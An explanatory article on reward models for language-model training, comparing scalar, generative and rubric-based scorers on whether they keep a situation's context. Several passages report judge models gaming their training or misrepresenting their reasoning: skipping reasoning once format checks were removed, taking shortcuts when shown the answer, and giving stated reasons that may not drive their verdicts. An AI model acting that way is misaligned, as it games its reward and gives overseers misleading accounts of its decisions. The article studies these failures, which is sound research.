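# Generative and rubric-based reward models: do they keep the context of a situation?

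## Reward models, and how a single score can lose the situation

A reward model scores a language model's answers so that developers can adjust the language model towards answers that score higher. Developers rely on reward models where no program can check an answer outright, such as when judging whether a letter is tactful or whether medical advice suits its reader. The best-known procedure for this adjustment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and for several years its reward models returned only a number. Between 2024 and 2026, many developers moved to generative reward models, which are language models that give their assessment as text, and to rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, sometimes written for a single prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish the older kind of reward model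 from the newer by whether the model generates anything besides its score.

Whether an answer is right depends on its situation: the request, what people said earlier, who is involved, the norms of their community, and the time. A scorer "flattens" when it gives the same verdict in situations that call for different verdicts. Researchers disagree about whether newer reward models flatten less than older ones, and following that debate requires knowing how the older ones work.

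### From comparisons to a score

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the usual pipeline in three stages. Developers fine-tune a language model on example answers, train a reward model on human comparisons, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards higher scores. For the comparisons, annotators read a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes their choices as judgements made under instructions, time pressure and a cultural context, and notes that an annotator may favour a longer response merely because it looks more helpful.

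Developers make a scalar reward model from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a linear layer that turns the network's final internal state into one number, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. The design is still in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training, runs its reinforcement learning against a scalar reward model with a length penalty.

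To get from choices to numbers, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

If responses A and B have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. If A scores 1 point higher, the probability that A is preferred is 73%, and if it scores 2.2 points higher, the probability is 90%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, using a loss of −log P for each pair, where A is the response that was preferred. The formula uses only the gap between the scores, so the scores have no natural zero.

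In the last stage, the language model under training, here called the trained model, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the trained model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting point. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that in the common outcome-level version, the whole response gets only one score, at its end. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each score, so that 1, 2, 2 and 3 become −1, 0, 0 and +1. It then divides these differences by the spread of the group's scores, and makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely.

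### What the scorer reads, and what cancels

Consider a manager who asks an AI assistant for written feedback on a colleague's report, having mentioned in an earlier turn that the colleague has just returned from bereavement leave. Two candidate drafts point out the same errors: a sales total that disagrees with the appendix and a missing comparison with last year. In the blunt draft, the manager opens with the errors and asks for a corrected version by Friday. In the gentle draft, the manager opens by welcoming the colleague back and asks what date would be manageable. Without the earlier turn, many people would choose the blunt draft, which is shorter and easier to act on. Suppose that most would choose the gentle one after reading about the bereavement leave.

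A scalar reward model outputs a single number, but it reads the whole prompt, including earlier turns. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested reward models on conversations by passing in all the turns, with the response under assessment as the last. A scalar reward model can therefore score the same response differently depending on whether the prompt mentions the bereavement.

But a reward model's scores can change with the turn without changing which response wins. Suppose a model gives the blunt draft 4.0 and the gentle draft 3.0 when nobody has died, and takes 1.5 points off every response to a conversation that mentions a death. When the conversation mentions a death, the scores become 2.5 and 1.5, and the blunt draft still wins by one point.

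Adding a term c(x) that depends only on the prompt gives a new reward, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For any two responses to that prompt, r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) − r(x, B), because c(x) cancels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses this to prove that such shifts leave every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that two reward functions that differ only by a prompt term also lead to the same optimal model in the last stage of training. GRPO removes the term directly by subtracting the group average. Context therefore matters only if it changes the ranking of responses or the distance between their scores. In the bereavement example, it has to lower the blunt draft's score more than the gentle draft's.

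The prompt term does matter when developers use reward models to filter training data, because they then compare responses to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted the prompt's average score, estimated from separate reference responses, from each response's score. This didn't change any ranking within a prompt, but the responses that six open reward models then selected were less helpful by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The prompt term contained information about which prompts had good answers, although it could not have helped anyone choose between two drafts to the same manager.

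### Labels pooled over unstated contexts

If the input is complete enough and the output can in principle respond to it, flattening has to come in somewhere else. One place is the labels. Suppose that annotators from two workplaces compare the blunt and the gentle draft, that all of them see the same conversation with the bereavement in it, and that nothing in the text identifies the workplace. In the first, where people expect plain dealing whatever has happened, 90% prefer the blunt draft. In the second 20% do. A reward model trained on each workplace separately would learn these gaps:

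| Labels from | Share preferring the blunt draft | Score gap, blunt minus gentle |
|---|---|---|
| First workplace | 90% | 2.20 |
| Second workplace | 20% | −1.39 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 55% | 0.20 |

The pooled gap of 0.20 describes neither workplace. It has the wrong sign for the second, so the reward model will rank the blunt draft first even though four in five people there would reject it. The ranking also depends on who did the labelling, since the blunt draft wins as long as more than about 43% of the labels come from the first workplace. The small size of the gap offers little protection in later training. In a GRPO group of just these two drafts, rewards are divided by their spread, so a gap of 0.20 produces the same push as a gap of 2.20.

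Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects annotators' feedback but isn't available to the reward model. Their main theorem is that, when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training orders responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, so collecting more labels of the same kind would not stop the model from averaging over the hidden context.

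Borda count also ignores how much is at stake for each person. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that replacing this information with other content gives 80% of customers one unit of benefit and takes ten units from the other 20% (the benefit figures are invented for illustration). The average customer loses 1.2 units (0.8 − 2.0 = −1.2), but the reward model still learns to prefer the change because four in five comparisons favoured it.

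Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, cite agreement between annotators as low as about 65% on pairwise choices. They also give cases in which a missing fact would reverse the preference, such as the country in a question about etiquette, or whether the person asking a medical question is a doctor. Some of the disagreement must be carelessness, and the 65% figure does not show how much comes from that and how much from missing context. The standard method does not separate the two causes either. On the usual reading of Bradley–Terry, described in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), each response has one fixed value for a given prompt, and differences between annotators are random noise around it. This is a poor description of two workplaces with steady and opposite habits.

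Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of scores for each response, which can show that the labels conflict. The distribution doesn't identify which workplace the manager is in, and Pitis and colleagues prefer to add the missing context to the input. No scorer, even one that explains its scores at length, has access to a workplace that the input doesn't mention.

### Weak use of the prompt

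A reward model can give too little weight to the bereavement even though, unlike the workplace, it is in the text. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*. Preference datasets rarely contain the same two responses under different prompts, so the training loss can fall even if the network learns only which responses look good in general. The researchers took a released reward model, kept pairs of responses from its training data, and swapped in other prompts. The gaps between the paired responses' scores stayed centred near their original values.

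They also tested a case in which a reward model needed the prompt to rank responses correctly. They added an instruction to some prompts in a preference dataset, asking for the shortest or longest possible answer, and reversed the label to match. A model that used the prompt could have learned both the original preferences and the length instructions. Instead, a small model of about a billion parameters, trained in the standard way, came to prefer responses that the original annotators had rejected. It averaged 46.4 on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models rank pairs correctly, compared with 52.0 for a model trained without the altered examples. When they prioritized pairs that could not already be ranked from the responses alone, the average rose to 51.6. This suggests that weak use of the prompt comes more from how the model is trained than from a limit of its architecture.

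A result from mathematics also suggests this, but it needs more careful interpretation. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a reward model choose the best of 16 solutions without the question. Average accuracy across four test sets was 66.1%, compared with 66.5% with the question and 64.4% with no reward model. But the scores changed a great deal when they kept the question and altered its numbers, so the reward model was using the question at least well enough to detect a mismatch. Deleting the question may remove little information because a worked solution tends to repeat the quantities it was given, whereas a feedback draft need not mention that someone has died.

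Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged reward model scores over each prompt's responses and found that, across prompts, these averages correlated with average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. The correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15 when one fixed instruction replaced the real prompts, so the reward models were using the prompts. But a prompt's average score cancels out when responses to that prompt are compared with each other.

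Training can tie a reward model's score more closely to the prompt. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the prompt's internal representation from a response, and used the reconstruction error as an extra signal for the reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. They had to switch the signal off for some safety examples, because a refusal that fits the situation can look off-topic beside a harmful answer that does what the user asked.

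### Compression to one number

An annotator who picks the gentle draft produces a single label. That label fits the lesson "be gentle with the bereaved", but it fits "be gentle", "open with a greeting" and "write more" equally well. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a basic weakness of Bradley–Terry training is that the label does not record which qualities decided the choice or how much each weighed, so the network has to infer this from patterns over many similar pairs. Only pairs in which nobody is bereaved and the blunt draft wins could rule out the broader lessons.

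The score also merges different qualities into one number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the method's limitations as "scalar collapse". Suppose the blunt draft gets 9 for candour and 3 for care, and the gentle draft gets 6 and 8. If candour carries 80% of the weight, the blunt draft wins by 7.8 to 6.4. If it carries 40%, the gentle draft wins by 7.2 to 5.4. A network that shifts these weights with the conversation can rank the drafts correctly in both cases and still output one number. A network that uses the same weights for all feedback requests will pick the same draft in both cases, even though the right choice differs. The two networks are hard to tell apart from their scores, because a score of 7.2 doesn't show the ratings or weights behind it.

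### Kinds of context

Stated context is whatever part of the situation appears in the scorer's input, and unstated context is the rest. Whether something is stated depends on what developers pass to the reward model as much as on what the user writes. For example, if developers pass only the final request and leave out the earlier turns, the bereavement becomes unstated, even though the model being trained had it in its input when it wrote the drafts.

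People who share a norm seldom write it down, so most community norms stay unstated. The reward model learns them from annotators' choices, which mix the norms of everyone who labelled. A company could state its own norms in an instruction to the assistant, and the two workplaces would then have different prompts.

Siththaranjan and colleagues count the date of a comparison as hidden context when preferences depend on it and the reward model never receives it. If manners at a workplace change after the labels are collected, the reward model keeps scoring by the old ones until someone retrains it. Facts stated in a conversation can also go out of date. If the manager reopens the same conversation a year later, it still contains the words "just returned from bereavement leave".

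### Four views of the newer methods

One view is that a judge, meaning a language model that reads the prompt and grades the response, will do better if it reasons in words first, because it can then connect a fact such as the bereavement to the draft it is grading. A second view favors a rubric written for the single prompt, which can list, before any grading starts, what this manager's feedback has to get right. A third view is that both methods only move the loss of context to another step, since someone must still choose the criteria, a judge must still apply them, and the trained model still receives a number at the end. The fourth view is that the context a scorer receives matters more than its form, so a plain scalar model told about the workplace could outperform a judge that reasons fluently but was not told.

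## The case for judges that reason in words before scoring

A generative reward model can comment on the case before it scores one of the manager's drafts. For example, it might write that the colleague has just come back from bereavement leave and may find a Friday deadline harsh. When it then scores the draft, its input includes this comment as well as the conversation and the draft itself.

Reasoning in words before scoring should help a judge take context into account. Preference datasets probably contain few examples of feedback to the recently bereaved, so a scoring layer may learn little about such cases from them. But the underlying language model has learned a great deal about grief, deadlines and office manners from ordinary text. A scalar reward model starts from the same kind of network but has to apply that knowledge in one pass. A judge that reasons in words can also write down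 what is relevant and use it in the verdict, even in a case that nobody has labelled. Developers can then inspect the reasoning and guess what went wrong if, for example, the judge ranks the blunt draft first and never mentions the leave.

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of reasoning on a model with no training as a judge. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, first picked the better of two responses without reasoning. It agreed with the labels in UltraFeedback, a large set of comparisons on general requests, 52.25% of the time, which is close to guessing. When it reasoned before choosing, agreement rose to 67.75%, and on RewardBench it rose from 60.60% to 75.18%. The reasoning results are majority votes over 32 samples, which may explain some of the gain.

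### Turning words into a score

Reinforcement learning needs a number, and Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, obtained one without adding a scoring layer. They gave a language model a problem and a proposed solution, asked "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and took the probability that the next word was "Yes" as the score. Training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions made "Yes" more probable after the correct ones and "No" more probable after the others. In this simple form the model writes nothing before its answer, so it works much like a scalar model. In the fuller form it first writes a step-by-step check, z, and the score becomes

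score = P("Yes" | problem, solution, z)

In one of the test problems, Tim cancels a $60 cable package, pays $10 for Netflix, and gets Hulu and Disney Plus, normally $10 each, at 20% off as a bundle. The proposed solution ignores the word "each" and prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16. Both verifiers had that word in their input. The scalar verifier scored the solution 0.999 out of 1, while the generative verifier recalculated the price of the bundle in its written check and scored it 0.0015.

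A written check can go wrong too, so Zhang and colleagues sample several, usually 32, and average the probabilities of "Yes":

score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K) / K

Suppose developers ask a judge whether each of the manager's drafts suits the situation, and sample four chains of reasoning per draft (the figures are invented):

| Chain of reasoning | P("Yes") for the blunt draft | P("Yes") for the gentle draft |
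|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The judge's reasoning in chain 2 covers the sales total and the missing comparison but omits the leave. If the developers had sampled only that chain, the blunt draft would have outscored the other, 0.90 to 0.40. Averaging corrects such an omission when few chains make it, but not when most do.

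In mathematics, using a generative verifier to choose among sampled solutions raised the share of grade-school problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. A verifier trained only on grade-school problems also raised the share of competition problems solved from 28% to 44.6%. Its detection of errors in competition problems could be marginal, though. It gave one wrong solution an average score of 0.438, just below one half.

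Mathematics also made it easier to produce training material. Zhang and colleagues first considered keeping every machine-written check that ended in the right "Yes" or "No", but many of these checks were poor because a guess is right half the time. They got better checks by giving the model that wrote them a reference solution. Feedback to a grieving colleague has no reference solution, so developers have to rely on people's preferences.

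### Learning verdicts from preferences

Mahan and colleagues' judge reads a prompt and two responses and outputs the letter of the better response, usually after some reasoning. Because it compares responses directly, it can represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a single score per response could not reproduce.

Preference datasets seldom include reasoning, so the researchers had the judge generate several chains of reasoning for each labelled pair. They first fine-tuned the judge on the chains that ended in the labelled choice, but its agreement with held-out labels was 67.4%, about the same as the untrained judge's. When they instead trained it to favour chains with right verdicts over chains with wrong ones, agreement reached 73.9%, level with a Bradley–Terry model. On data unlike the training set, they report that the judge beat Bradley–Terry models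 by 10 to 45%.

One of their examples shows how the training can improve a judge's attention to a request. A user asks for the names of two ocean animal species. One response gives two and the other gives three. The untrained judge credited the longer list for being more comprehensive. The trained judge noted that the user had asked for two and chose the response that gave two.

Flaws in the labels affect this kind of training too. In the example of the two workplaces, 55% of the pooled labels favoured the blunt draft. Training would keep reasoning that defends the blunt draft for those labels and reasoning that defends the gentle one for the other 45%. Nothing in the text would indicate when each applies, so the judge might learn to argue well for either.

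### Principles, critiques and repeated sampling

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, which adds a step before the critique. The judge reads the query and the responses and writes principles for that query, which are close to a prompt-specific rubric. It then criticises each response against these principles and gives it a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

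The researchers run the judge several times, shuffle the responses before each run, and add up the scores. If three runs give the blunt draft 8, 5 and 4 and the gentle draft 6, 8 and 7, the totals are 17 and 21. Different runs can produce different principles, so a consideration missing from one run can still affect the total through the others. The totals also allow finer distinctions than a single score out of ten.

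A second model, the meta reward model, estimates whether each run's principles and critique are correct, and its estimates guide the vote. If it excludes the first run, in which the judge perhaps wrote no principle about the leave, the totals become 9 and 15. The meta reward model is a scalar reward model, so although DeepSeek's judge reasons in words, a single number for each run determines whether that reasoning counts.

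An early experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that writing principles helps a judge little unless the principles are good. On the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, the language model GPT-4o scored 76.1 without principles, 75.9 with its own, and 77.8 when the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct scores. Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, went from 59.1 to 64.0 with its own principles and to 68.0 with the filtered ones. The filter used the labelled answers, so the filtered results show how well a judge could do if it could find good principles unaided.

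### Rewarding the judge, and using its verdicts as rewards

Developers rarely have labels for good reasoning, so they reward the judge based on its verdict. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-GRM receives a reward of 1 if it gives its highest score to the response that the labels rank best, and −1 otherwise. GRPO then uses this reward to make everything the judge wrote, including its principles, more or less likely. Developers hope that the judge will reach the right verdict more often when its reasoning picks out the right considerations.

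*Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar reward for a judge called Branch-and-Rethink. In the first turn, the judge selects a few criteria from a fixed list of nine, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems. In the second, it rereads the responses with those notes and picks a winner. The judge loses points for a wrong verdict and far more for text in the wrong format. Rewarding the judge for predicting the strength of the preference, on a scale from −3 to 3, worked less well than rewarding the choice alone.

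A judge that only names winners doesn't provide the number that GRPO needs for every response. One solution is to compare each response with a reference response and use the probability of the winning letter as the score. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this often fails when the judge reasons first. Once its reasoning has favoured response A, the letter A is almost certain, whether A was slightly better or far better.

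They count wins instead. Each response in the group gets a reward proportional to the number of others it beats:

r(x, yᵢ) = α × (number of responses j for which the judge prefers yᵢ to yⱼ)

Here α is a scaling factor. If four drafts have a clear order, they get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. GRPO subtracts the average, which gives 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If the verdicts are circular (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), the researchers ask the judge repeatedly and look for the order that contradicts the fewest votes. For larger groups, they compare each response with "anchor" responses from a reference model and count how many anchors it beats. The anchors stay the same while the trained model changes.

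Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B against several reward models of the same size and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests. When the trained model also reasoned before answering, it scored 33.2% after training against a scalar reward model and 35.8% after training against a generative model's letter probabilities. It scored 41.3% when the reward instead came from the generative model's anchor wins, with eight votes per comparison. It is hard to say how much of this gain comes from the generative model's reasoning, because that model was also trained on human-written explanations as well as preference labels and used many more calls. The main experiments also did not convert the scalar model's scores into win counts.

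Counting wins is also a small Borda count, with the judge in place of the annotators, so it doesn't account for the stakes either. A judge may describe in its reasoning precisely how a draft would hurt the colleague, without any of this reaching the trained model.

### Comparisons with scalar models

Jiao and colleagues compared Branch-and-Rethink with many earlier reward models. The table below shows four of their results and adds a scalar model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on curating preference data. Their main comparison doesn't include that model.

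| Model | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 70.9 |
| GPT-4o | General model used as a judge | 86.7 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Reasoning judge | 86.0 | 72.7 |
| Branch-and-Rethink 14B | Reasoning judge | 92.1 | 85.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 96.4 | 92.8 |

The pairs in RewardBench cover chat, reasoning and safety. *ReasonGRM* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes RM-Bench as a test of whether a reward model can detect subtle differences in content and resist the influence of style. Both responses to each RM-Bench prompt come from the same language model, so a reward model cannot pick the better response by recognizing which of two models is generally stronger.

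In the comparison by Jiao and colleagues, the scalar model leads by 3 points on the broader test, while the reasoning model, with a fifth of the parameters, leads by 15 points on the test of subtle errors. That fits the cable example, where the scalar verifier missed one word in a plausible solution. However, Branch-and-Rethink took 15.9 seconds per comparison, while the scalar model took 0.25 seconds on the same hardware.

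Neither benchmark tests whether a judge reverses its preference between two responses when a change in the situation makes the other one right. A reward model could score well on both benchmarks and still choose the blunt draft whether or not the situation includes a bereavement. Better results on RM-Bench make it more plausible that a judge uses small details of the input, but they are indirect evidence about flattening.

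Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scalar model weakens even the indirect evidence, because it beats Branch-and-Rethink on both benchmarks. A variant trained on more data reached 96.0 on RM-Bench. The smallest Skywork model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 74.4 there, above the 70-billion-parameter scalar model in the table. A scalar model's trouble with subtle errors therefore seems to come largely from its training data, which agrees with what Mao and colleagues found when they changed which pairs the training emphasised.

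The models in such comparisons also differ in data, size and starting model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) removed most of these differences in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* by training several kinds of reward model from the same 4-billion-parameter language model on the same preferences. On held-out data of the same kind as the training set, the scalar model matched the reference rankings better than the generative one, with a Kendall's τ of 0.673 against 0.588 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). On RM-Bench, the generative model did better. LatentRM, in the last row, is the researchers' own hybrid.

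| Model | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 71.9 | 71.1 | 65.0 | 94.8 | 75.7 |
| Generative | 75.0 | 90.9 | 66.4 | 93.1 | 81.3 |
| LatentRM | 78.5 | 90.9 | 66.8 | 95.1 | 82.8 |

Almost nine tenths of the generative model's lead comes from mathematics. In chat, the category nearest to the manager's request, the lead is 3.1 points, and Lee and colleagues ran each experiment only once. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where style is most misleading, the generative model scored 75.9 and the scalar model 61.6. That 14.3-point lead is encouraging for anyone worried about a judge that rewards polish.

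Results on a second benchmark, PPE Correctness, are less encouraging. On its instruction-following questions, the scalar model scored 64.1 and the generative model 52.3, while guessing would score about 50. These questions test whether a response obeyed explicit instructions in the prompt, so one might have expected reasoning to help. Perhaps a small model is bad at checking such instructions in words. The result shows that a judge can write at length about a prompt and still get wrong what the prompt asked for.

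### Designs that combine reasoning and a scoring layer

In LatentRM, a language model first writes criteria, an evaluation of each response and a score out of ten for each. A copy of that model with an added scoring layer, or scalar head, then reads the conversation, the responses and this text. It converts its internal state just before each written score into the final reward for that response. Lee and colleagues train this scoring model to give a high probability to the ranking people chose, using a version of the Bradley–Terry formula for more than two responses. They train the writing model with a reward that rises with the probability the scoring model gives that ranking after reading the text.

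LatentRM did better overall than either approach alone, averaging 72.1 on PPE Correctness, compared with 65.8 for the scalar model and 64.0 for the generative one. Like the generative model, though, it scored below the scalar model on instruction-following, with 55.4. The researchers then trained a language model against each reward model and had another model compare the responses, correcting for length. Responses from the model trained with LatentRM won 58.5% of comparisons with those from the model trained with the scalar reward model, and 51.5%, close to a draw, with those from the model trained with the generative one.

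*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves computation by reasoning at length only on some questions. It first generates several quick answers in parallel. If at least 80% of them agree, it returns the common answer without further reasoning, which happened for about 58% of the benchmark questions. Otherwise it writes out several chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best.

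The method suits hard questions on which quick answers disagree, but quick answers may also agree when they all miss the same context. If five quick verdicts all favour the blunt draft because none of them accounts for the leave, agreement is 100%, and the system skips the reasoning that might have considered it.

### Do the stated reasons drive the verdict?

A critic can accept these gains and still doubt that the written reasoning reveals how the judge reached its verdict. Putting the reasons first does not show that they affected the decision. The network may favour the longer draft from the start, write three sentences about tact, and then choose the longer draft. A reader would wrongly conclude that the judge had taken the bereavement into account.

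Some training methods make it more likely that a judge's reasons are an afterthought. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) train a separate model to justify a preference label it has already been given. They use it to add reasons to a million labelled comparisons, and train a judge on the result. The judge learns to give its reasons before its verdict, although the reasons it learned from were written after the verdict was known. The researchers select against generic reasons by favouring texts that are probable for the particular case and improbable otherwise, but a specific reason can still be an afterthought. Liu and colleagues found a related problem with DeepSeek-GRM. When they included the right answer in the judge's prompt, the judge sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks.

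Rewarding a judge for accurate verdicts does not ensure that it reasons well. Chen and colleagues show that a judge can reach the right verdict through convoluted or uncertain reasoning, and a reward based only on the verdict scores that reasoning the same as a clear argument. They tried to select better reasoning chains using the probability the model assigned to both the reasoning and the answer. Fine-tuning on the selected chains gave a score of 92.11 on RewardBench, compared with 91.98 for the model that generated them. Either the selection did little to improve the reasoning or the benchmark could not detect the improvement. When Jiao and colleagues removed their format checks, the judge learned to skip the reasoning and output only its choice.

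LatentRM separates the words from the score further. Its scalar head often ranked responses correctly when its written scores ranked them wrongly. This helps accuracy, but a developer who read only the written scores would have been misled about the reward.

There is also evidence that the content of a judge's notes affects its later verdicts, at least on average. In Branch-and-Rethink, replacing the first turn's notes with a general instruction to look again lowered performance by up to 2.8 points. A developer could test whether a particular reason mattered in a particular case by deleting the sentence about the leave from the judge's reasoning, or replacing it with a false one, and letting the judge finish. If the blunt draft still loses by the same margin, something else decided the verdict.

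Reasons that fail this test can still help developers find errors. If a judge writes that the colleague was on holiday, a developer knows that at least one thing has gone wrong and can look for similar mistakes in other cases. A correct mention of the bereavement is weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong, because the judge could have written it and still chosen on other grounds.

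## The case for rubrics written for each prompt

When a judge writes its reasons and its verdict together, developers can't be sure that the reasons led to the verdict. With a prompt-specific rubric, someone writes the reasons down before the judge reads either of the manager's drafts. The rubric for this prompt requires feedback that names both errors and doesn't impose a deadline on a colleague who has just returned from bereavement leave. The judge then answers narrow questions, such as whether the draft welcomes the colleague back, and a formula turns the answers into a reward.

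Written criteria let people find mistakes before training starts. If a scalar reward model ignores the bereavement, developers have to infer that from its scores, but anyone who reads a rubric can see that it leaves the bereavement out. An expert can then add the missing criterion, and can also supply context that the conversation lacks. In the workplace where people expect plain dealing, for example, a manager could delete the criterion about deadlines.

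A rubric also makes it harder for a judge to overlook in one draft what it noticed in another. In the earlier example with four chains of reasoning, one chain omitted the leave and favoured the blunt draft. If the rubric has a criterion about the leave, the judge has to apply it to every draft on every run.

All this depends on the rubric's writer understanding the situation well. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help to "improve my Spanish". A writer who takes the words literally will reward lists of beginner vocabulary, which may be useless to someone who already speaks the language. The project's rubric writers therefore first read several responses to a prompt, then restate in their own words what the user wants and why. They base the criteria on that restatement, so that training rewards the model for reading the context.

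### From general principles to single conversations

Developers gave language models general written standards before they wrote standards for individual prompts. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) credits with pioneering the use of feedback from AI instead of people. In this method, a language model criticises and compares responses using a fixed list of principles that is the same for every prompt. A principle about being considerate has to cover both a prompt about a bereaved colleague and a request for a recipe, so the model has to work out what the principle requires each time.

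OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards (2024) grouped safety-related requests by the kind of reply each should get and set standards for each group. A request for help with a crime calls for a short refusal that doesn't lecture the user, while a message about self-harm calls for a more sympathetic reply. A language model judged whether short statements about each response were true, such as that it contained an apology, and the researchers added a weighted sum of the results to the score from an ordinary reward model. The same rules would still apply to two messages about self-harm from very different people.

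HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark, has a separate rubric for each of its 5,000 health conversations. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, nearly ten per conversation. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one task, in which a user who takes cough syrup every morning and has an energy drink every day feels jittery and asks whether to worry. The rubric gives 7 points for recommending a check of the exact ingredients on the syrup's label, 9 for advising the user to change their caffeine intake and see whether the jitters improve, and 9 for recommending medical evaluation if there are signs such as severe anxiety or panic. A sample response met the first two of these criteria and missed the third, so on these three alone it would earn 16 of 25 points, or 0.64. A general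 rubric for health questions could hardly include the criterion about caffeine.

### How *Rubrics as Rewards* builds a rubric

HealthBench uses its rubrics to test models. Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics as the reward during training, for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Paying physicians and scientists to write that many rubrics would have been expensive, so the researchers had GPT-4o write the medical ones and o3-mini write the science ones.

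The language model receives the question and a reference answer, which stands in for an expert's knowledge. It is instructed to write 7 to 20 criteria, each with a short title, a one-sentence description and a weight. A criterion is essential if a response that misses it is invalid, important if it strongly affects quality, and optional if it is nice to have. A fourth category, pitfalls, covers common mistakes. Each criterion must make sense by itself, so that a reader with no expertise can check it. The models wrote 7.5 criteria per question on average, close to the minimum.

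One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast is risky. The generated rubric gives 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending about 150, and 4 for explaining why the first dose is only partial. A judge relying on the formula alone might reward an answer of 780, but the rubric lets it mark that answer down even without knowledge of the risk.

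### Turning criteria into a reward

In what Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately, and a formula combines the results:

r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and w_j is the weight of criterion j. The value c_j is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets the criterion and 0 if not. If the only criterion is a match with a known correct answer, the formula gives the ordinary reward for tasks that a program can check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics as useful for such tasks too, because checking only the final answer ignores the reasoning behind it.

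Suppose a rubric for the manager's request lists three desired features, with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and one fault, with a weight of −4. The researchers phrase faults as things to avoid, so this one becomes a fourth criterion with a weight of +4.

| Criterion | Weight | Gentle draft | Blunt draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names both errors in the report | 5 | Met | Met |
| Gives a date for the corrected version | 3 | Missed | Met |
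| Welcomes the colleague back | 2 | Met | Missed |
| Avoids setting a deadline without asking whether it is manageable | 4 | Met | Missed |
| Score | | 11/14 ≈ 0.79 | 8/14 ≈ 0.57 |

The gentle draft wins. A third draft that suggested a date and asked whether it was convenient could meet all four criteria and score 1. If nobody had died, the rubric's author would have no reason to include the last two criteria. The blunt draft would then score 8/8 and the gentle one 5/8, so the blunt draft would win even though the judge applied the same formula.

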